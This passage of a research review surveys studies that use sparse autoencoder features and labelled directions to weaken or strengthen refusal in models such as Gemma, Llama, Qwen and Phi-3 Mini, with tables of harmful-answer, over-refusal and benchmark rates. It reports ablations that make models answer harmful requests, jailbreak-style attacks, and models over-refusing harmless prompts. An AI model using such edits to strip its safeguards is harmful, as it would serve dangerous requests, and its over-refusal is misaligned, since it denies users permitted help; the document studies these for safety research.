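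Selecting features by attribution alone did poorly because attribution considers only the first token of the reply. In Gemma, the top features it found were about things like creativity and programming syntax. Selecting features by alignment with the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma, where it probably favoured features from the layer the direction came from. Combining the two rules worked in both models. The researchers kept a few well-aligned features at every layer, then ranked those by attribution.

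The rules also differed in how much they damaged other abilities. The table gives cross-entropy loss on replies to harmless instructions (lower is better) and accuracy on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Edit | Gemma loss | Gemma GSM8K | Gemma ARC | Llama loss | Llama GSM8K | Llama ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.291 | 62.2 | 73.7 | 0.145 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
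| Labelled direction | 0.337 | 59.8 | 69.4 | 0.150 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Features by alignment | 0.321 | 57.6 | 72.1 | 0.215 | 84.3 | 77.8 |
| Features by activity difference | 1.012 | 23.2 | 63.1 | 0.251 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| Features by attribution | 0.353 | 60.0 | 73.8 | 0.219 | 85.5 | 79.2 |
| Alignment, then attribution | 0.310 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 0.224 | 84.2 | 77.6 |

Choosing features by activity difference lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by 39 points, while the combined rule lowered it by about 2. The combined rule also did slightly less damage to Gemma than the labelled direction did. In Llama, editing any of the sets of features raised the loss more than the direction did and lowered the ARC score further.

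The researchers selected and tested features on the same requests, so the results show which selection rule finds influential features for a known request but provide little evidence about new requests. They also multiplied features by a negative number, which is a stronger edit than removing them because it pushes them past zero. A rise in harmful answers therefore doesn't directly measure whether the features are necessary for refusal.

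The main experiment tested whether the models represent harm and refusal with different features. Yeo and colleagues took seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm, that the models refused more than 80% of the time, and selected a set of features for each. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories. They called these refusal features and the rest harm features. (Joad and colleagues also found features shared between kinds of refusal.) Yeo and colleagues then suppressed one group while holding the other at its original values. In every category, suppressing the refusal features produced more harmful answers than suppressing the harm features selected for that category. In Llama, suppressing the harm features alone had little effect.

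That result could mean that the harm features are irrelevant. To check, the researchers suppressed the harm features again, this time leaving the refusal features free to respond, and measured their activity at the end of the prompt. The suppression rate is the fraction of activity lost:

suppression = (A − A') / A

Activity fell by an average of 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. With random sets of features, each 100 times larger, it fell by only 5% and 19%, respectively. The probability of the opening token "I" also fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

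Harm features therefore seem to contribute to the refusal features' activity. But about half of that activity remained, so the refusal features must also receive other input, perhaps from harm features that the selection missed.

The labels for the two groups of features are less certain than the measurements. A feature for harmfulness in general would be active in all seven categories, so this method would label it a refusal feature. The two groups also aligned similarly with the refusal direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.23 and 0.19.

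Disguised requests, whose wording makes a harmful aim look innocent, give better evidence that the features are named correctly. Yeo and colleagues had another model rewrite disguised requests in openly harmful terms, and kept the pairs in which the model being tested answered the disguised version and refused the open one. The refusal features were 73% less active on the disguised version in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama, while the harm features were 49% and 10% less active. When the model refused both versions, the refusal features were only 18% and 10% less active on the disguised one. These comparisons involve no edit to the model, so they suggest that the features track refusal in ordinary use.

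The researchers also trained classifiers on plainly worded requests and tested them on disguised harmful requests that the models had answered. They counted a classifier as correct if it grouped the disguised requests with harmless ones. In Llama, a classifier trained on the full activations did this for only 3% of the disguised requests, compared with 66% for one trained on the refusal features. Llama had evidently answered these requests even though its full activations still contained the information that they were harmful, which fits the separation that Zhao and colleagues found between directions for harmfulness and refusal.

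### A feature that writes the opening word

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions it cannot answer, and also decomposed a refusal direction into features. The model was asked 784 factual questions. It refused 147, all about events after its training data ended, and answered 402 wrongly. Its refusals almost always began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff".

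The study ranked 32,768 SAE features in three ways: by how strongly the refusal direction activated them, by how closely they aligned with it, and by how much more active they were on refusals than on wrong answers. Feature 2191 was the only one in the top eight of all three lists. It promotes the word "as" and was active on every refusal and 49% of the wrong answers. Other high-ranking features related to hedging, official language, politeness and apology.

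Steering the model strongly enough along feature 2191's direction made a refusal opener the most likely first token on all 30 questions tested, each of which the model had originally answered wrongly. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as low as 88%. The apology feature had been active on 97% of refusals, but steering along its direction at the strengths that worked for feature 2191 never made the model open with an apology. Among the features tested, only 2191 had a clear causal effect on the opening word.

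Only about a third of the steered replies ended as refusals. The others opened like refusals but went on to answer the question, so scoring only the opening token would have shown complete success. When the study forced replies to begin with a refusal opener and left the activations alone, about a third also became refusals. On these questions, the feature seems to act entirely through the first word.

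The result may not carry over to safety refusals, since it concerns questions the model could not answer. The study steered along the feature but did not ablate it, so it did not directly test whether the feature is necessary for refusal. The SAE accounted for only half of the variance in the activations, so other causes could lie in the half it did not reconstruct. Still, the study shows a risk for any rule that selects features by their activity, since the apology feature predicted refusal almost as reliably as feature 2191.

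### Activity is poor evidence of influence

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured this gap between activity and influence directly. They used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each model. Their eleven tasks included recalling capital cities, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. None of the tasks involved refusal, so the findings are about SAE features in general.

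For each feature, they compared three quantities. The first, the regression coefficient, is the slope of the best straight-line fit between the reading along the feature's direction and the log-probability of the answer across ordinary prompts. The second, attribution, is the effect predicted from the model's sensitivities, as described above. The third is the effect they measured by steering a small distance in each direction. They chose the features with the largest regression coefficients for each task, which gave 380 feature-task pairs.

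The coefficients were about 130 to 400 times the measured effect (median for each model). The coefficient had the wrong sign in 21% of pairs in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in GPT-2, with the other two models in between. In GPT-2 it therefore predicted whether steering would raise or lower the answer's probability no better than chance. Attribution had the right sign in all 380 pairs, and its size was almost exactly right.

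A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how a value can correlate strongly with a model's output without influencing it. Suppose a model stores the same number in two places, x and y, and computes its output from y alone. On ordinary prompts x and y are always equal, so a regression of the output on x gives a slope of 1, but editing x doesn't change the output. Testing more ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal this, because x and y differ only when someone edits one of them.

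Guo and colleagues fitted their regressions at the last token of the prompt, but many features were active only on earlier tokens. For about a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the regression predicted that ablation would have no effect, while attribution predicted that it would have one. When the researchers ablated single features, attribution correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the regression. These figures exclude ablations that had no effect and count predictions of no change as wrong.

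Attribution matched the effects of steering almost perfectly partly because the edits were small, changing the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over such a short distance. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a feature's highest observed activity, attribution's error was more than half the size of its estimate in 39–60% of pairs, depending on the model. Edits that change refusal tend to be large, so attribution is likely to be less accurate for them.

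Refusal is also harder to reduce to a single output measure than a factual answer, whose probability Guo and colleagues could track. Yeo and colleagues had to use the first token of a refusal, and attribution alone then picked irrelevant features. Attribution predicts a feature's effect on whatever measure the researcher chooses. Ranking features by their activity on unedited prompts can also miss features that matter, since Prakash and colleagues found some that stay inactive until an edit suppresses earlier ones.

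### Features against a labelled direction

If SAE features isolate refusal better than a labelled direction does, editing them should change refusal with less disturbance to the model. Luo and colleagues tested this in three Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the refusal direction from harmful prompts alone, subtracting the average activation for prompts the model answered from the average for those it refused. This removes much of the difference in harmfulness that affects the usual comparison with harmless prompts. They then ranked features by alignment with that direction, so editing the features and editing the direction had the same target and differed only in how they changed the model.

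The comparison depends on how edits are matched for size. Luo and colleagues compared edits of equal size, measured relative to the residual stream. They counted an answer as harmful only if it was coherent and a safety classifier flagged it, then repeated the scoring with a second classifier. In Gemma 2 9B, feature ablation at first appeared more efficient than editing along the labelled direction because it produced more harmful answers for the same total change. However, the features all came from one layer, while the edit along the labelled direction was spread thinly across every layer.

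Restricting the labelled direction to the same layer reversed the result. At every edit size, it produced coherent harmful answers more often than feature ablation did, by up to 29 percentage points. The same happened when the researchers replaced the direction with its projection onto the space spanned by the selected features. That space contained what was needed to change refusal, but ablating the features one by one was less efficient than using the projected direction.

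Feature ablation kept a large advantage in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but for those models the researchers report only the comparison with edits to every layer, which had been misleading in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the apparent harmful answers were identified by only one classifier. The second classifier agreed with it barely more than chance would predict, and the model's reasoning had collapsed. Yeo and colleagues had likewise found that choosing features by alignment alone yielded poor ones in Gemma 2 2B.

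No single feature turned refusal on or off by itself in these experiments. When Luo and colleagues instead tried to make the models refuse more, steering along the labelled direction preserved capabilities better than editing features did.

*REINS*, published in August 2026, compared ways of using SAE features to increase refusal. Its main test used Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a base model that gave harmful answers to 90% of a set of disguised requests. Ding and colleagues adapted three earlier methods. The first suppresses features that are more active on harmful prompts than on matched safe ones. The second learns a steering vector within a small group of features. The third, CorrSteer, adds features whose activity correlates with refusal in the model's own replies.

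Their own method uses attribution to find the features that support the harmful reply the model has begun to write, and sets them to zero. It also strengthens features that are active on scripted refusals. An optional gate applies both edits only when the prompt's features resemble those of harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of 300 requests with each outcome. "Collapsed" covers empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable text, and the last column gives the share of answers that changed on a general-knowledge and science quiz.

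| Method | Harmful | Refused | Other safe reply | Collapsed | Quiz answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Random features | 90.4 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful–safe difference | 65.0 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 6.2 |
| Learned vector | 78.4 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Correlation with refusal | 43.7 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 26.4 |
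| REINS with gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Suppressing features selected by the harmful–safe difference cut harmful answers by 25 points without adding any refusals, but most of the reduction came from collapsed text. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, CorrSteer gave no harmful answers because all of its replies had collapsed. CorrSteer also needs examples of the model refusing, which a base model seldom produces.

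REINS raised over-refusal from 3.7% to 22.3% on harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, and the gate brought it back down to 4.7%. The figures with the gate are low because it rarely opened on harmless prompts, and the features themselves were no more selective than before.

Ding and colleagues also tested each of the two feature sets alone. Suppressing the harmful features mostly produced safe replies that did not refuse, while strengthening the refusal features left many harmful answers in place. These results may not describe how a chat model refuses, since the main model had no refusal training. In the instruction-trained Gemma 3 1B, REINS lowered harmful answers from 82.0% to 51.7% but raised refusals only from 3.0% to 21.3%. The comparison also omits a labelled direction, so it cannot show whether features work better than one.

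### Whether better selection closes the gap

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the poor results in these comparisons come from the choice of features, not from the dictionary. The results from Yeo and colleagues support this argument, since the same dictionary gave very different results under different selection rules. Guo and colleagues likewise found that sets chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, in every model and task they compared.

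Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, attribute part of the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features score well on activity and others do not, even if they would steer the model equally well. In one test, they kept the top half of a selected set of features and replaced the rest with features drawn at random from a wider band of the ranking. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original.

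Their remedy is to include features that write in nearly the same direction as the top-ranked ones. They tried it with four selection rules on sentiment, toxic language and conflicts between a prompt and the model's stored knowledge, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. Most of the feature-based methods had already beaten steering with a difference in means. The exception was the knowledge-conflict task in Gemma, where the difference in means scored 60.3% and the four feature-based methods scored 58.5–59.8%. Including the similar features raised these scores to 59.5–60.1%, though differences this small are within the variation between runs.

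Liu and colleagues did not test refusal, so the comparison by Yeo and colleagues remains the best evidence that feature selection matters for refusal. Better selection also tends to need more supervision. The combined rule that worked in both of Yeo and colleagues' models starts from a labelled direction and then uses the tokens that begin a refusal. It therefore loses most of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders, which is that they find features without labels.

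### Whether a second dictionary has the same features

Another problem with selecting features is that many of them can change when an SAE is retrained on the same data with a different random seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that the features from different runs still spanned similar spaces. One proposed explanation is that the unstable features carry little information individually and fall into small groups, and that each group spans roughly the same space in every run but the SAE divides that space differently each time.

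The features an SAE learns also depend on how much text it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of text and paired their features with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A pair counted as a match only if both the encoder and decoder directions were very similar. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features matched, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet the 50-million-token SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another SAE would contain the same features.

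A numbered feature, such as 2191 in Qwen3-1.7B, is specific to one SAE. Another SAE trained on the same model might split its role among several features or merge it with something else. Claims about the space spanned by a group of refusal features are more likely to hold across SAEs. In Gemma 2 9B, Luo and colleagues also changed refusal more by steering within such a space than by ablating the features themselves.

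Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second SAE for the two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. The regression coefficients again far exceeded the attributed effects, so the mismatch between features' activity and their influence is not specific to one SAE.

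## Measurements of side effects

An edit to refusal is selective if it leaves four other properties of the model unchanged, and each needs its own test. The model should still answer harmless requests, including those that merely look harmful. It should keep any refusals that the edit did not target. Its knowledge and reasoning should be as good as before, and its writing should still be fluent.

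| What should stay the same | Usual tests | What the tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmless requests | Over-refusal rate on XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench-Hard or WildGuard's safe prompts | Refusal of ordinary requests, since most of these prompts resemble harmful ones |
| Refusals of other kinds | Refusal rate on a separate set of prompts for each kind | Any kind without its own prompts |
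| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU and ARC-Challenge (multiple choice), GSM8K (mathematics) | Damage to long, open-ended answers |
| Fluency | Perplexity on ordinary text, checks for repetition | Fluent text that is wrong or off the subject |

WildGuard is both a classifier and a test set of 945 safe and 754 unsafe prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

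An ablation can greatly lower the score on one test while barely changing the results of others. When Luo and colleagues ablated a large random set of SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, the GSM8K score fell from 70.0 to 38.3, but the MMLU score fell only from 69.2 to 68.1 and over-refusal stayed near 1%. A GSM8K answer takes several written steps, any of which can go wrong, whereas an MMLU answer is a single letter.

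Fluency needs a separate check because a scorer can misclassify incoherent text. Luo and colleagues had a person read 30 replies from a strongly edited model. A safety classifier had marked these replies as harmful, and an automatic check had marked them as incoherent. All 30 were nonsense. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of how readily refusal features steer a model, drops collapsed replies before it computes the refusal rate. This keeps nonsense out of the rate, but readers then need to know how many replies the filter removed.

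### Strengthening one feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) gave an early and detailed warning about side effects in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more unsafe requests. In its refusal of one harmful request, they found 52 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens. They then fixed each feature in turn at a high strength while the model answered 250 WildGuard prompts. Feature 22373 raised refusal of unsafe prompts the most, so they used it in the main experiments at two strengths. The 250 prompts came from the same test set as the main WildGuard results, which may slightly inflate those results.

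The feature was compared with two other methods. One was a system prompt that told the model to behave responsibly and resist repeated attempts to get around its rules. The other, attention steering, made some attention heads concentrate on that system prompt. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | WildGuard unsafe refused | WildGuard safe refused | XSTest safe refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
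|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33 | 6.03 | 21.60 | 68.80 | 65.00 | 82.50 |
| System prompt | 69.50 | 18.10 | 55.20 | 68.00 | 67.20 | 83.50 |
| Attention steering | 91.60 | 56.40 | 71.50 | 56.30 | 63.80 | 69.10 |
| Feature, milder | 90.65 | 40.63 | 36.40 | 58.62 | 60.11 | 69.98 |
| Feature, stronger | 96.02 | 68.36 | 45.60 | 35.98 | 53.82 | 35.56 |

The stronger setting made the model refuse nearly all of WildGuard's unsafe prompts, but also two thirds of its safe ones. The milder setting already gave most of the benefit. The stronger one raised refusal of unsafe prompts by 5 points more and refusal of safe prompts by 28, and lowered the MMLU score by another 23 points. Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal across eleven directions.

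The system prompt increased refusal on WildGuard much less than steering the feature did, but it hardly affected the quiz scores. It also worked well in longer conversations, where another model had up to ten turns to get a harmful answer from Phi-3 Mini. These attempts succeeded 56% of the time without steering, 43% and 33% with the feature steered at its two strengths, and 29% with the system prompt.

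O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the benchmark questions, so over-refusal doesn't explain its lower scores. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far too often. Scores fell in all the subject groups, and in high school world history they fell from 81% to 27%, about what guessing would give. The college mathematics score fell only 5 points, but it started at 35%, so it had little room to fall. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction didn't cause the drop either, since the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K when run on reconstructed activations with no feature changed.

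O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with feature 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy, to test whether strengthening refusal features is especially harmful to performance. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the steered model brought up Kant. Strengthening this feature could lower benchmark scores even more than strengthening the refusal feature did. They conclude that the damage reflects a general limitation of feature steering rather than a trade-off between safety and ability.

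In the initial search, the philosophy feature also cut refusal of unsafe prompts from 58% to 34% and raised refusal of safe ones from 6% to 30%. Some of this change may come from how responses were scored, since a digression on philosophy neither answers a request nor clearly declines it.

Gentler edits did less harm to benchmark scores. The researchers slightly strengthened feature 22373 and a second refusal feature, then tested the model against an attack that uses text strings optimised to prevent refusal. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell only to 65.8% and GSM8K rose to 84.5%. They did not report over-refusal at this strength, so the full extent of the side effects is unknown.

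A replication in Llama 3.1 8B gave a milder version of the same result. Refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0% and refusal of safe ones from 3.1% to 11.9%, while MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.65%. The main results table also gives 60.65% as the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts, up from 8.00%. This looks like a copying error, because the appendix lists 8.00% for the same feature at the same strength, so over-refusal on XSTest probably did not change. The appendix also shows that reasoning can fail abruptly, with GSM8K dropping to 7.1% at the next strength up while MMLU was still at 53.1%.

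### What the rates would mean in use

In real use, harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so a small rise in over-refusal can affect more people than a large rise in warranted refusal. If a share p of all requests is harmful, the number of extra harmless refusals for each extra harmful one is:

(1 − p)/p × (rise in over-refusal rate)/(rise in refusal rate)

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful and the other 9,900 are harmless. At the WildGuard rates for Phi-3 Mini's stronger setting, the model would refuse about 38 more of the harmful requests and 6,171 more of the harmless ones, or about 164 additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one. The ratio is 106 for the milder setting and 107 for the system prompt, so those two are about equally inefficient by this measure.

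These ratios probably overstate the problem for ordinary traffic. Many of WildGuard's safe prompts imitate tricks for getting around safeguards, such as role play and elaborate hypotheticals, and few everyday requests look like that. The steered Phi-3 Mini refused none of the quiz questions. If over-refusal of everyday requests rose by only 1 point, the ratio for the stronger setting would be 2.6 instead of 164.

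But the benefit could shrink too, because many of WildGuard's unsafe prompts are also disguised. On XSTest, where the unsafe prompts are plainly worded, Phi-3 Mini already refused 90.5% of them, and the stronger setting raised this only to 94.0%. With a 3.5-point gain and a 1-point side effect, the ratio would be 28.

Over-refusal can also extend to prompts that don't look suspicious. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* steered two Qwen3 models along a refusal feature and tested them on WildGuard's safe prompts and on everyday instructions, mostly from Alpaca. In Qwen3-1.7B, over-refusal rose by 14 points on WildGuard and 10 on the everyday instructions; in Qwen3-4B, it rose by 26 and 28. So a developer would need to measure over-refusal on a sample of real traffic.

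### Separating over-refusal from warranted refusal

Steering a model towards refusal makes it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce refusals of harmless requests without reducing refusals of harmful ones. They computed two difference-in-means vectors, each from 128 prompts of each type. The first, v, is the usual vector, computed from harmful and harmless requests. The second, w, replaces the harmful requests with harmless ones that the model tends to refuse.

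Ablating w by itself did not work. In Llama 2 7B it raised the share of answers on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, from 14.8% to 100%. But the share of harmful requests that the model answered also rose, from 2.3% to 46.1%. The two vectors overlap, so removing one removes part of the other. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap first:

w' = w − (w·v)v

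Here v has length 1. If v = (1, 0) and w = (3, 4), the overlap is (3, 0) and w' is (0, 4). For an activation h = (5, 2), ablating the direction of w gives (2.24, −1.68), which cuts the reading along v from 5 to 2.24. Ablating the direction of w' gives (5, 0), which leaves the reading along v at 5.

The next table shows the results of ablating w' in five chat models, giving the percentage before the edit and then after it. One harmful set has 128 requests similar to those used to compute v, and the other has 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a separate safety test.

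| Model | Harmful answered | JailbreakBench answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | XSTest safe answered | OKTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3.2 → 2.3 | 5 → 5 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61 → 66 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.1 → 6.1 | 4 → 6 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96 → 95 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.6 → 5.4 | 3 → 5 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59 → 65 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
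| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 → 2.3 | 2 → 4 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67 → 68 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.3 → 0.8 | 5 → 5 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67 → 66 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

The edit made every model answer more OR-Bench-Hard prompts, with little change in harmful answers or MMLU scores. ARC-Challenge scores fell by at most 1.1 points, and perplexity rose by at most 0.2. The edit was far more selective than strengthening a feature in Phi-3 Mini, though the two edits have opposite aims.

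The largest improvements are on OR-Bench-Hard, which also supplied the over-refused prompts used to find the vector w. On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts, the changes range from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6. The XSTest column covers only 66 prompts, which the researchers chose because Llama 2 7B was especially likely to refuse them. The XSTest result for that model is also uncertain, because this table gives 42.4% and another table in the paper gives 57.6%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one may be a refusal rate.

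Harmful answers rose slightly in some models. In Llama 2 7B they went from about 2 of 128 to about 7, which is too few to measure the increase precisely. One possible reason for the rise is that Wang and colleagues removed the overlap between vectors from the same layer and token position, but then ablated w' at every layer. At other layers, w' may still overlap with the vectors for warranted refusal.

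Much over-refusal also remained after the edit. Llama 2 13B still refused about 73% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, and answered only when the researchers removed less of the overlap. Some over-refusal therefore seems to depend on what harmless and harmful requests have in common, in this case violence. Removing less of the overlap made the models answer more prompts of both kinds, although Llama 2 13B still rarely gave harmful answers.

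After the ablation, the researchers also added v back to strengthen warranted refusal. This lowered scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but raised the TruthfulQA score from 45.3 to as much as 64.6. They attribute the rise to the model declining more questions, because TruthfulQA's scoring of written answers favours caution. This makes the TruthfulQA losses seen after ablating refusal directions harder to interpret, since a change in that score can reflect willingness to answer as well as knowledge.

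### Predicting side effects before steering

Researchers usually discover side effects by running the edited model on many tests. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether easily computed statistics about an SAE feature could predict the side effects of steering along it. Duan steered along 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) while the model processed encyclopaedia text. The features were not chosen for their relevance to refusal.

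Duan measured the stability and collateral of steering. Stability is how consistently steering shifts the output scores in the same direction across passages. Collateral is the number of SAE features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output. Collateral might be predictable because, under the linear approximation behind attribution, a steering direction will disturb many later features if it overlaps with the directions they are sensitive to.

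Duan therefore used predictors such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbours', how often it activates alongside other features, and how strongly its direction contributes to the output scores.

A regression on these statistics ranked unseen features moderately well. For the raw count of later features that changed, not divided by the size of the effect, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama (1 is a perfect ranking). The best predictor varied by model. Crowding among feature directions was the strongest predictor in GPT-2, while in Llama the link to the output scores best predicted the number of changed features.

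The practical test was to choose features by their predicted side effects and steer along them on new text. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral than those predicted to be messy, but they were no more stable. In Pythia, the clean group was more stable, but no difference in collateral was confirmed. GPT-2 was the only model in which the clean group did better on both measures. Each group had 25 to 32 features. The benefit of choosing features this way was less consistent when the Llama experiment was repeated with a larger dictionary.

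This could help researchers discard poor candidates early, but they would still need to test the edited model. Collateral counts changes in internal features, and Duan did not check whether that count predicts over-refusal or lower quiz scores. The main experiments also used one fixed steering strength, whereas the damage in Phi-3 Mini grew steeply with strength.

### Random-feature controls

Showing that a feature is specific to refusal requires a comparison with unrelated features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in June 2026, included such a comparison. Steering Qwen3-4B along the chosen refusal feature raised refusal of XSTest's unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 95.0%, while steering along a random feature cut it to 2.3%. On a mixed set of harmful requests, steering along the random feature lowered refusal from 76.0% to 1.2% in Qwen3-4B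 and from 41.7% to 0.3% in Qwen3-1.7B.

The random feature may have reduced refusals by disrupting the models' internal representations rather than by making the models more likely to help. Pushing too hard along the refusal feature itself also brought refusal close to zero, which the study attributes to this kind of disruption. The study scored refusals only by searching for stock phrases and did not check fluency, so it would have counted gibberish as an answer.

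The random-feature control supports the claim that the chosen feature can raise refusal, because editing a random feature did not. But it would undermine a claim that some feature is necessary for refusal if the only evidence were a fall in refusal under an edit of this size. For example, if editing a candidate feature lowers refusal by 70 points and random edits of the same size lower it by 68, only 2 of the 70 points are specific to the candidate.

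Other random controls have had much smaller effects. *Angular Steering* (2025) changes behaviour by rotating activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. When two random directions defined the plane, five of six models showed little or no effect, and the sixth, Qwen 2.5 3B, behaved erratically. In the Phi-3 Mini search, 39 of the 52 features left refusal of unsafe prompts within 10 points of its original rate. Those 52 were not random, since all were active on a refusal, but they show that steering strongly along a single feature does not usually eliminate refusal.

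A random control that has no effect can also mislead if its edit is smaller than the one it is meant to match. Ding and colleagues matched their control by the number of features set to zero. But most features are inactive on any given token, and zeroing an inactive feature does nothing. Luo and colleagues found that ablating a chosen set of features in Gemma 2 27B changed the residual stream by about 28% of its length, while ablating a random set with the same number of features changed it by 2%. The random set's lack of effect on refusal is therefore weak evidence that the chosen features are special. A fairer control would match the layer and the size of the change, use many random draws, and check every reply for fluency.

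### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Much of the damage to harmless requests comes from editing the model's activations on every input. Conditional steering is meant to avoid this by editing them only when a request appears harmful. O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version that strengthened feature 22373 only when the WildGuard classifier marked a prompt as unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts and 9.1% of its safe ones, and its MMLU score was 66.2%. In the base-rate example, the number of extra harmless refusals per extra harmful one falls from 164 to 11.

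These figures may be optimistic because the classifier's developers also built the test set. The same classifier scored the refusals. The model used the SAE only on prompts the classifier marked as unsafe, which makes the feature's side effects less frequent but no less severe. The 2.6 points lost on MMLU must therefore come from questions wrongly marked as unsafe. The model gets no extra protection against disguised requests that the classifier marks as safe.

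Other methods use the model's own activations to determine when or how strongly to steer. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), CAST steers when it detects a particular pattern of activations, while AdaSteer adjusts the strength using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a steering vector that depends on the input. Training pushes this vector towards zero on harmless prompts and towards the refusal direction on harmful ones, so the method needs no separate decision about when to steer.

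In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) compared these three methods with unconditional steering. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, they had another model write 19 variations that kept the harmful aim and 10 that were harmless. Five of the harmless variations had the same structure as the original, and five had its most alarming words. The table gives results for two of the models. "Harmful refused" covers the original prompts and their harmful variations.

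| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU change | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.9 | – | 18.2 | 1.2 | – |
| Unconditional | 88.4 | 52.2 | −6.2 | 87.1 | 71.6 | −17.2 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 29.2 | −0.1 | 58.5 | 23.2 | −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 34.7 | −5.8 | 87.6 | 13.3 | −4.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 26.2 | −2.5 | 65.8 | 5.2 | −10.2 |

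All three methods caused less over-refusal than unconditional steering, and in Gemma, AdaSteer did so without reducing refusal of harmful prompts. But the steered models still refused many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. With CAST, Llama's MMLU score barely changed while its over-refusal rate rose tenfold. MMLU questions seldom look harmful enough to trigger CAST, so the benchmark mostly measures the model with steering switched off. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, AlphaSteer raised over-refusal only from 0.8% to 4.2% but lowered the MMLU score by 10 points.

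Wang and colleagues compared their ablation, which applies to every prompt, with SCAN, an earlier method that uses a classifier to decide how to steer the model. Llama 2 7B answered 91.8% of XSTest's safe prompts with SCAN and 85.2% with the ablation. However, it also answered 6.5% of the unsafe prompts with SCAN and none with the ablation, and its MMLU score was lower with SCAN (40.5 against 47.2). The SCAN figures come from that method's own paper, so differences in testing may account for part of the gap.

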